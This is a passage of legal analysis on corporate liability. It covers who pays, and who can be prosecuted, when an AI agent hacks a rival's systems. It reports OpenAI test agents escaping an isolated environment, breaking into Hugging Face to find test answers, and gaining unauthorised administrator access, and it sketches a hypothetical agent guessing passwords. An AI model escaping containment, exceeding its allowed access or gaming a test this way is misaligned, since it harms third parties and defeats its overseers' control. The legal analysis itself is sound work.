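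Luskin also worries about the second problem, that companies may adopt programmes as "window dressing" to earn a lower fine. But they would have even more reason to do so if a programme could win an acquittal, so this concern counts at least as much against his proposal as against the present rule.

Companies may also monitor too much. The economists Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes argue that very heavy penalties could lead a firm to spend more on auditors and consultants than the crimes would have cost society. Luskin thinks the federal rule probably causes too little monitoring, too much, or both in different firms, but admits this is "plausible speculation".

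### Too broad and too narrow

Most critics say the federal rule makes too many companies liable. Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, agrees that it is wrong to hold a company liable when it tried hard to stop a rogue employee. But he thinks the more serious problem is that the rule misses many cases in which the organisation itself is to blame.

Criminal law can miss wrongs spread across several employees because a company is ordinarily guilty only if some employee is guilty. Suppose the sales team at a company called Larkfield promises customers that every parcel is insured. The finance team cancels the insurance to save money and assumes that somebody will tell sales. Nobody does, and for a year customers pay for cover that does not exist. The sales team did not know its promise was false, and the finance team made no promise, so perhaps no employee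 has committed fraud. In that case, under the ordinary rule, neither has Larkfield. Combining employees' knowledge, as the First Circuit did in Bank of New England, would help to prove that Larkfield knew the insurance was gone, but not that anyone intended to cheat the customers.

Thomas argues that people most readily blame an organisation in these cases. Large firms routinely divide up work, so the rule becomes harder to apply as a firm grows. This may be one reason prosecutions fall disproportionately on very small firms. He expects the problem to get worse as companies hand more decisions to algorithms.

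He thinks an overly broad rule is easier to manage than an overly narrow one, because prosecutors can decline to charge a careful company but cannot properly charge one that the rule doesn't cover. That is true, but it will not reassure a company facing an unreasonable prosecutor, because the company cannot enforce the Justice Department's guidance in court. The victims of Larkfield's missing insurance also have civil remedies, and could sue for breach of contract without identifying any one employee who knew everything.

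Diamantis (2020), in *The Body Corporate*, argues that both faults arise because courts use one test to decide what a company did and what it was thinking, although these are separate questions. If someone trips over an extension cord, whoever put it there caused the fall, but is to blame only if he knew, or should have known, that people might walk past. Diamantis argues that the law is too quick to treat any employee's guilty mind as the company's. He also thinks it is too slow to recognise that a company can cause harm through its systems, or through the combined acts of many employees. On this approach, a court could find that Larkfield had misled its customers and consider separately whether it had done so dishonestly.

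### What a conviction adds to a civil penalty

All these proposals assume that companies should sometimes face prosecution. The legal scholar V.S. Khanna questioned this in a 1996 article subtitled "What Purpose Does It Serve?" A company cannot go to prison, and a civil agency could impose the same fine, revoke the same licence and require the same supervision without having to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Khanna thought that standard was justified mainly because it keeps innocent people out of prison.

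Friedman's *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) sets out this case before replying to it. Khanna explains the present law historically. When the Supreme Court decided *New York Central* in 1909, civil regulation was undeveloped, so prosecution may have been the only way for the government to act against a company. Several federal agencies can now demand documents and testimony in civil investigations. Khanna also doubted that the stigma of a conviction has much effect. Customers who get their parcels on time may not care that Larkfield pours waste oil into a river. Fischel and Sykes reached a similar conclusion, and thought that prosecuting Exxon over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill gained nothing. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, most economists agree that a civil fine would be enough, though Arlen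 does not.

Friedman replies that Khanna, Fischel and Sykes consider only deterrence, while a conviction also expresses the community's condemnation. A shopkeeper may lose as much money to a better competitor as to a thief, but only the thief treats her as someone whose rights do not matter. By convicting him, the community declares that he was wrong about her worth. Friedman thinks the community cannot express this through damages or civil penalties.

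Friedman concedes that the strictest form of retribution, Immanuel Kant's, does not suit companies. Kant thought the state must punish a wrongdoer out of respect for his dignity as a human being, and a company has no such dignity. But Friedman argues that condemnation requires only that the wrongdoer have an identity people can judge and be able to express attitudes through conduct. He finds evidence of corporate identity in the 1999 protests against a takeover of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which one protester called "a living, breathing organism". He also relies on a 1978 Supreme Court decision that protected companies' right to spend money on public debate. He reasons that if a company can tell voters what is right, the public can tell the company that it has done wrong.

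The ice-cream protest shows that people talk about companies as if they were alive, but not that a company can deserve blame. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler, whom Friedman cites, thought that blaming a company makes no more sense than blaming a dagger or a fountain pen. But Friedman needs only the weaker claim that the public can understand a conviction as a judgment on the company's conduct, and that claim seems right.

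Khanna's better objection is that the government can condemn a company in other ways, such as by winning a civil case or holding a news conference. Buell partly answers this in *The Blaming Function of Entity Criminal Liability*, arguing that legal process gives the blame clarity and authority and therefore does more damage to the company's reputation. Unlike a news conference, which gives only the government's opinion, a criminal verdict follows a trial in which the company could defend itself.

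If condemnation is the main benefit of prosecuting companies, deferred prosecution agreements are hard to defend. Under one such agreement, eBay paid a penalty and admitted what its employees had done to the Steiners, but no court convicted it. The penalty and admission may be enough to deter other companies, but they are a weaker form of condemnation than the one Friedman describes.

### Evidence on deterrence

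Nobody has shown convincingly that prosecuting companies prevents more crime than suing them. Khanna, in *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation*, reports that earlier studies, including his own, found little reason to think that corporate criminal liability deters much more than civil liability. Luskin calls the data on how criminal liability affects compliance "inconclusive". This is partly because researchers cannot count undiscovered crimes. If recorded fraud rises after a company starts monitoring, there may be more fraud, or the company may be finding more of it.

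The evidence on individuals is better. Arlen and Kornhauser cite a review in which the criminologist Raymond Paternoster found that the perceived severity of punishment "plays virtually no role" in explaining whether people offend. The business scholar Eugene Soltes interviewed scores of white-collar criminals and found little sign that they had weighed the risk of punishment. But he could not interview people who had considered a fraud and been frightened off.

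The likelihood of punishment seems to matter more. Arlen and Kornhauser cite van Rooij and Fine's book *The Behavioral Code*, which suggests that punishment begins to deter once its likelihood reaches 25 to 40 percent. The book also reports that seat-belt use in the United States rose from 10 percent to more than 50 percent after states required it, even though the police rarely punished anyone. This suggests that a law can change behaviour partly by making clear what is expected of people. But drivers give up nothing by wearing a seat belt, whereas a clerk who stops padding invoices may lose his bonus.

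It is far from certain that the 25 to 40 percent range also applies to corporate crime. If it does, a Larkfield clerk may ignore a 10 percent chance of detection but probably not a 40 percent chance, so the government would gain more by getting Larkfield to monitor him than by doubling the fine. With no discount for monitoring, doubling the fine would also widen the gap between Larkfield's expected fines with and without monitoring, from $1.4 million to $2.8 million.

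## Who pays when an AI agent causes the harm

Suppose a human buyer at Larkfield Parcels guesses a password, gets into a rival's computer system and copies its prices to help Larkfield compete. The rival can sue him and can also make Larkfield pay, because he is an employee who was trying to serve his employer. This is true even if Larkfield trained him well and forbade hacking. If Larkfield's AI purchasing agent does the same thing, the rival loses just as much but has a weaker claim against Larkfield.

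### The missing tort

Respondeat superior applies only if the employee committed a tort. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and the law imposes duties only on persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. The AI purchasing agent cannot commit a tort, so Larkfield cannot be vicariously liable for what it does.

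If nobody can trace the harm to careless design, instructions or use by a human, the law treats it much like harm from a natural event and the victim bears the loss, as Huberman explains in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021). This is more likely with systems that learn, because neither the designer nor the user may be able to predict what such a system will do. Huberman also doubts that courts could extend the strict liability that covers explosives and wild animals to autonomous machines, because explosives and wild animals are unusually dangerous, while a machine may well be safer than the person it replaces.

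The rest of the test is easier to apply. Larkfield sets the purchasing agent's goals, decides what it can access and can switch it off, which is more control than it has over any human employee. Frolic and detour hardly arise, because an agent has no personal errands to run. The nearest equivalent may be an outsider hijacking the agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads. A court might then decline to hold Larkfield liable, as it might with the owner of a stolen van.

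The missing tort matters most when the company has been careful, because a careless company is liable for its own negligence anyway. Suppose a human buyer and an AI agent would each cause outsiders $20,000 of harm in an average year, however careful Larkfield was. Larkfield pays for that harm if it employs the buyer but not if it uses the agent. It would save money by using the agent even if the agent cost $10,000 a year more to run, and the victims would bear the $20,000 loss. Diamantis (2022) writes in *Employed Algorithms* that some companies have already noticed this and are automating quickly to limit their liability.

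### Proposals for filling the gap

The simplest proposal is to ask whether the act would have been a tort if a human had done it. LawAI calls this the "fictive" approach. It doesn't require a new kind of legal person, and people already talk this way when they say a chatbot infringed somebody's copyright. Lawyers can similarly call the King of England's acts lawful or unlawful even though nobody can prosecute him.

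This works well for the purchasing agent, because a human buyer could have done the same thing. But LawAI objects that agents will increasingly do things no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Suppose 500 copies of an agent each send a rival's website one harmless request, and together the requests crash it. If the right comparison is with 500 strangers, nobody did anything wrong, but if it is with one person who sent all 500 requests, somebody may have done something wrong.

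LawAI prefers to give AI agents legal duties without legal rights. This is part of its proposal for "law-following AI", under which developers would design agents to refuse illegal actions. An agent with duties could commit a real tort, so respondeat superior would apply without a legal fiction. Legislatures could also write duties for AI agents alone. Comparing the agent with a human would not work for those duties, because no human could break them.

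A legal duty on an AI agent does little by itself, however, if the agent has no money to pay damages. Courts would also have to decide what counts as intent or carelessness in software. Some people also worry that blaming the AI would help its owner avoid liability. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI liability, quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that companies could profit from AI without being liable for the harm it does. Duties for agents need not have this effect, since an employee's own duties do not excuse his employer. Still, a legislature should not create duties for agents without also making somebody else pay.

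Diamantis proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company should then be liable for the harm just as if the algorithm were a human employee. Larkfield's purchasing agent seems to qualify, but it may have two employers. The developer trains and updates the agent and earns a fee from it, while Larkfield gives it instructions and saves money on supplies. English courts have held two firms liable for one borrowed worker, so the test can still work with two employers, though this could make many cases more expensive. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis later set out criteria for any such rule, including good outcomes and a realistic prospect of adoption, and concluded that most of the available models fail them.

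In a 2024 article, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should use objective standards for AI agents because present agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. Negligence law similarly judges a driver by what a reasonable driver would have done. They also argue that a company should not owe less care when it replaces a person with software.

Choosing the standard is hard, though. An agent may make a tenth as many mistakes as a human buyer, but some may be mistakes no sensible human would make. Whether it seems reasonable can then depend on whether a court looks at its overall record or at the mistake that caused the harm. Some torts, such as fraud, also depend on what the wrongdoer knew. If courts infer an intention to deceive from a false statement, a company could be liable for fraud because of an agent's error that would have been an honest mistake if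 a human had made it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a victim may not be able to tell which agent caused the harm or whose agent it was, because agents can copy themselves, divide up a task and disappear. The article proposes creating separate legal entities for agents. These entities could own property, make contracts and be sued, but they may have few assets. If Larkfield put its purchasing agent in an entity with $20,000 and the agent caused $200,000 of harm, the rival might collect only $20,000. A legislature could require more capital or insurance, but it would have to estimate how much harm such agents are likely to cause.

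Legislatures can also avoid the question of whose tort it was. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. If a self-driving Larkfield van ran the red light, the pedestrian would not have to prove that anybody had been careless. The Act would not help a company whose computers an AI agent has entered.

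### The company's own carelessness

Without vicarious liability, the rival's most natural claim is that Larkfield itself was negligent. Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property, and an AI agent easily counts as property.

Suppose Larkfield told the purchasing agent to get the lowest prices "whatever it takes", gave it unrestricted access to the internet and ignored an alert that it had been trying passwords on another firm's site. The rival would have a good case that Larkfield was negligent. Now suppose Larkfield limited the agent to approved suppliers, tested it for a month and checked its records every day, but the agent got round the limits in a way nobody had seen before. The rival would probably fail to prove negligence. If a human buyer had done the same, Larkfield would be liable in both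 cases.

Even if Larkfield was careless, the rival may not recover all its losses. Suppose the rival spent $50,000 repairing its systems and lost a $150,000 contract because Larkfield knew its prices and undercut them. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses, where the claimant has suffered no injury or damage to property. The rival might still recover the repair costs if the agent damaged its data, but recovery for the lost contract is more doubtful.

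The rival could also rely on federal and state computer-access laws, which are criminal statutes but also let some victims sue for damages. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes an early case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent. The agent had allegedly used customers' accounts to enter password-protected parts of the site and disguised its activity as human browsing. A federal judge ordered the developer to stop for the time being, and did not accept that a customer's permission was necessarily enough. The order is on hold during an appeal.

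That developer was arguing that its agent was entitled to be there, so the developer's knowledge was hardly the main difficulty. These statutes generally require knowing or intentional access, and nobody at Larkfield knew what the purchasing agent was doing. The rival would have to find a human at Larkfield whose knowledge was enough to meet that requirement.

### Suing the developer over a defective product

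If Larkfield bought the agent from a developer, the rival could consider suing the developer. In the United States, the seller of a defective product can be liable for harm the product causes even if the seller was not careless. Baker McKenzie expects the rules on defects, component parts and failures to warn to be important in California cases about AI agents.

However, the law is unsettled on when software counts as a product. The claimant must also prove a defect, usually by showing that a safer design was available or that the product's risks outweighed its benefits. An agent that enters the wrong system once in ten million tasks may not be defective under these tests, even if that one mistake is expensive. Product liability also has its own rule against recovering purely financial losses. Claims are mainly available against businesses that supply the product, so a firm like Larkfield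 that only uses it is not normally liable on this basis.

The European Union's new product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

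Only individuals can claim under these rules. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work at all. If a defective AI agent wiped a customer's family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them. Larkfield's rival is a company, so it could not use the directive to claim for its lost contract.

### When an AI system speaks or buys for the company

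A company can be liable for what its AI system tells a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the chatbot told him he could book at full fare and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight.

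In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 after its chatbot gave a customer incorrect information about a policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt, the customer, should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy and, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot".

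The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the company itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not have to find that the chatbot had committed a tort. This kind of claim is available to someone who reasonably relies on what an AI system says on a company's behalf. A Larkfield customer could bring one if the firm's chatbot wrongly told him that his parcel was insured, but the rival could not, because the purchasing agent didn't tell it anything. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

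Responsibility for contracts is easier still to assign. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 10,000 boxes when Larkfield wanted 1,000. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, Larkfield cannot escape the contract merely because an "electronic agent" made it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to Larkfield, which the Act leaves courts to decide. If Larkfield had given the agent an account with the supplier and paid for its orders for months, the supplier would have a strong case.

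### What California's AB 316 bars

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not raise the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The statute does not make the company vicariously liable or supply the tort that vicarious liability requires. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The committee also said there were no examples of a defendant winning with the argument the bill prohibits, so the law mostly blocks that argument before a court can accept it.

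The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. An amendment of 2 September 2025, recorded in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), clarified what defendants could still argue. The bill's final text preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. The table shows how this would probably apply if the rival sued Larkfield for negligence in California.

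| Larkfield's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent acted by itself, so Larkfield is not responsible | No |
| No reasonable firm could have foreseen what the agent would do | Yes |
| Another hacker caused the damage | Yes |
| The developer hid test results that showed the danger | Yes |
| The rival had left its system open to anyone | Yes |

The first two arguments are similar in practice. Larkfield can use expert testimony that the agent's behaviour was unprecedented to show that the company took reasonable care, but not to ask the jury to blame the agent instead. Courts will have to draw the line between the two arguments, and a careful company may still win.

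### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-known test of these rules began in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack. It had put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated and, according to a later lawsuit, had removed safeguards it uses in its products. As the broadcaster KQED put it, OpenAI had told the agents to hack but not to "leave the building". By OpenAI's account, once the agents were out, they inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

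The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to a complaint described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI found out days later, when Hugging Face told it. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI later said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

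If a human security tester had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the usual question would be whether he was acting within the scope of his employment. OpenAI would argue that it had hired him to attack practice systems. Hugging Face would reply that he was still trying to finish the task OpenAI had given him, and it would have a good chance of winning. Because the testers were AI agents, anyone who sues must instead connect the break-in to OpenAI's own conduct.

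The weeks before the attack matter for that reason. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which draws on the first lawsuit's complaint and a report in *WIRED*, gives the alleged sequence. Agents had escaped to the internet by 26 May. On 5 July OpenAI took offline an internal system that the agents had compromised, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. The agents were using Hugging Face credentials by 10 July. If this is right, OpenAI will struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

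### The private suit

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it had not sued by late September. On 29 September a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice that is unfair or breaks another law.

The other law in this case is California's computer-access statute. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused others to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI's employees or officers did so "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", where willful blindness means deliberately avoiding finding out. LASST points to decisions such as disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks that they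 could not solve as intended. It also argues that OpenAI is unfairly leaving others to bear the cost of its unsafe decisions.

LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through AI agents. It is not seeking damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped an injunction would make the whole industry change how it develops AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

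LASST has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. That may be enough, since in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the same law on a similar basis.

Proving knowledge looks harder. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but AB 316 doesn't prove that any human at OpenAI knew about this break-in. LASST's best evidence of knowledge is the earlier escapes, but OpenAI could have known that agents might get out again without knowing that they were inside another company's systems. OpenAI may also argue that AB 316 does not apply, because it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff" and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST can reply that the hack took up its staff's time.

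### California's suit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a suit that depends less on who knew about the Hugging Face attack. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. He also claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading its users and the public about its testing.

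Both claims are about OpenAI's own decisions, so Bonta does not need to prove that an AI agent committed a tort. He argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and he blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

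The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Bonta says the full extent is still unknown because OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

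These allegations would help prove foreseeability, but a judge must still decide whether testing AI models can be a public nuisance at all. California courts have applied the doctrine to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. But that hazard was already in the houses, while much of Bonta's case concerns what OpenAI's agents might do in the future.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, the profits from the alleged misconduct, an injunction and an order to remove the danger. The total penalty would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. It would be $100,000 if a court counted 40 misleading statements, but $250 million if it counted 100,000 users who were misled.

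OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

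Common practice among laboratories is evidence of reasonable care, but it does not prove it, because an entire industry can be careless. If agents had escaped at other laboratories too, the danger would have been easier to foresee, which would weaken the defence. The improvements since July may persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary, but they do not show that the earlier tests were safe.

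Some politicians want new legislation instead of more lawsuits under old laws. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported a bipartisan push by several U.S. senators to make the developers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

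### The purchasing agent under each route

The table shows how current American rules apply to the rival's $200,000 loss under two versions of the facts. The careless Larkfield ignored the password alert, while the careful Larkfield limited, tested and monitored its agent.

| The rival's claim | Careless Larkfield | Careful Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability, if a human buyer did it | Yes | Yes |
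| Vicarious liability, if the AI agent did it | No | No |
| Larkfield's own negligence | Probably yes, at least for property damage | Probably no |
| Computer-access law | Doubtful | Probably no |
| Product liability | Against the developer, but difficult | Against the developer, but difficult |

The careless Larkfield's liability under the computer-access laws depends on whether its staff read and understood the alert. If a manager read it, realised that the agent was breaking into other firms' systems and let it continue, the rival could argue that he knowingly caused the later intrusion. If the manager never opened it, Larkfield was still careless, but it is much harder to argue that anyone there acted knowingly.

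**The developer's share.** Suppose the developer was negligent too, and a jury puts 40 percent of the blame on Larkfield and 60 percent on the developer. If the whole $200,000 is recoverable, California law lets the rival collect all of it from either company because the loss is financial. If Larkfield paid in full, it could then seek $120,000 from the developer. In a state that makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, Larkfield would owe $80,000, and the rival would have to collect the other $120,000 from the developer.

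Even if Larkfield was careful, it can become liable after the intrusion for using the copied prices. If the prices are a trade secret, the rival can sue anyone who uses them while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained them improperly. Larkfield's managers may not have known this when they first saw the prices, but they will once the rival writes to tell them. If they then keep using the prices to win contracts, they are committing a wrong themselves, and the company is liable for it under the ordinary rules on employees' wrongful acts.

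## Whether a company can be convicted for what its AI agent did

If a human buyer at Larkfield Parcels guessed a password and copied a rival's prices to help the firm, a federal prosecutor could charge both him and Larkfield. If the firm's AI purchasing agent did the same thing and nobody at Larkfield knew, the prosecutor probably couldn't charge anyone. The rival could still sue Larkfield for negligence, but prosecutors couldn't charge the firm on that basis, because neither federal nor English law makes it a crime to cause a computer break-in through carelessness.

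### The missing guilty mind

American federal courts attribute almost any employee's crime to the company, and British law now does the same with a senior manager's crime. Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that both rules require a human who acted with mens rea. The law treats Larkfield's AI purchasing agent as property, not as an employee or senior manager, so even if the agent planned the break-in step by step, it committed no crime that could be attributed to Larkfield.

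Prosecutors cannot establish the required mental state by combining what different people knew, the method used in *Bank of New England*. The purchasing agent's log may record every password it tried, but if no employee has read it, there is no human knowledge to combine.

A person who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime is still guilty of it. If Larkfield's head of purchasing tells the agent to break in, he is as guilty as if he had typed the passwords himself, and Larkfield could be guilty through him. Criminal law has long treated an adult who sends a small child to steal as the thief, and software is more clearly a tool than a child is. Cases are harder when everyone at the company wanted the agent to obey the law, or never thought about it.

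### What the hacking statute requires

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm briefing, sets out its main offences. The one closest to the purchasing agent's conduct is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. This offence covers practically any computer connected to the internet.

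In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court compared the question of whether access is **without authorization** to whether a gate is up or down. Here the gate was down, because the rival protected its prices with a password, which the agent guessed. If the prices had been on an open web page, there would have been no gate, and copying them would probably not have been hacking.

Sometimes an AI agent enters a computer system with somebody's permission but does more than that person asked. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that courts should presume that an agent has its user's access rights, but only for the task the user gave it. Suppose Larkfield has an account with a box supplier. On this view, the purchasing agent may log in to order boxes, but not to look through other customers' invoices.

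**Intent** is much harder to prove. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites the Justice Department's instruction that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of access, why it was unauthorized. Nobody at Larkfield knew that the agent was in the rival's system.

A warning can change this. In Amazon's civil suit against Perplexity, the developer of an AI browser agent, the judge found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* explains that Perplexity kept entering Amazon's systems after a letter telling it to stop, and deliberately evaded Amazon's attempts to block it. If the rival sent Larkfield such a letter and a manager then sent the agent back for more prices, the manager could hardly claim not to know.

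### What *Morris* settles

The best precedent for a program whose author lost control of it is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show that security was poor, and he designed the worm to spread without attracting attention. It was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep the worm out, so he had it copy itself one time in seven even if the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Machines at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

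Morris argued that he was not guilty because he had not meant to do any damage. The federal appeals court in New York held that "intentionally", in the version of the statute then in force, applied only to the access, not the damage. It also rejected his argument that he had only exceeded his permission to use some of the computers, because the worm got in by exploiting flaws in other programs and guessing passwords. He was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

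*Morris* shows that someone can be guilty of hacking without choosing each computer or directing each step. Cohen and colleagues think it supports a case against an AI company, because the worm spread without further direction from Morris. But Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas Larkfield told its agent to buy supplies, and OpenAI says it meant to keep its agents inside a test environment. The court did not decide whether a company intentionally accesses a computer when its software enters one the company wanted it to stay out of. If anything, the opinion favors the company, because the court explained that Congress had changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to focus on people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files.

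Cohen and colleagues also rely on a 2021 civil case in which a car manufacturer sent a remote software update that allegedly damaged customers' cars. The court allowed the claim to proceed. The same distinction applies here, since the manufacturer meant to send the update to those cars and was mistaken only about its effect.

Their main argument relies on a part of the CFAA that mentions recklessness. They suggest that a company could be liable if it disabled an AI model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it connected to the outside world. That may well be reckless, but the offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then recklessly causes damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access. The offence would not cover what the purchasing agent did anyway, because the statute defines damage as impairing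 data or a system, and copying a price list does not do that.

English law has the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the defendant must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the Act may not cover a company that recklessly or negligently releases a system capable of hacking. Another section covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the defendant knew the act was unauthorised.

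### Replacing "AI agent" with "employee"

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, other companies disclosed similar incidents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the detailed reports on OpenAI. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", according to Johnson.

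Ohm is right that the acts match the crime. If employees had stolen credentials and broken into another company to complete a task for OpenAI, prosecutors could have charged them and probably OpenAI as well. But replacing the AI agent with employees adds the one element missing from the real case, a person with criminal intent. An employee who uses stolen credentials normally knows he is not allowed in, and a jury can infer his intent from what he did. The reports do not show that any human at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening.

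Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told the same hearing that hacking laws could be hard to use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended tort law, consumer-protection law and strict liability for AI developers. His comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the law than of a crime by OpenAI.

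Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, reached a similar conclusion about the present law. He told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge". He also doubted that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. This second point is less convincing, because Congress could make it a crime to recklessly release any software that breaks into computers, whether it is an AI agent or a worm.

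Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees with Bailey about what companies know. Kajunju argues that the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they could, but that a company can no longer say so after a second, third or fourth incident. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges OpenAI missed warnings before the July attack, which is possible evidence of what the company knew.

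A company can know that its agent is capable of a crime without knowing that it is committing one. Suppose the purchasing agent breaks into somebody's system once in every 10,000 tasks, and Larkfield gives it 100,000 tasks a year. Larkfield should expect ten break-ins, and the chance of at least one is more than 99.99 percent. In one sense it knows that break-ins will happen, just as a builder who puts up hundreds of towers knows that some workers will probably die. But nobody would say that the builder knowingly killed them. Criminal courts usually require knowledge of the particular act, and the Justice Department's instruction on the CFAA also concerns the particular access.

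Kajunju's argument would be much stronger for an offence that required only recklessness, because a company that has seen its agents escape several times and runs the same test again is aware of the risk.

### What prosecutors have said and done

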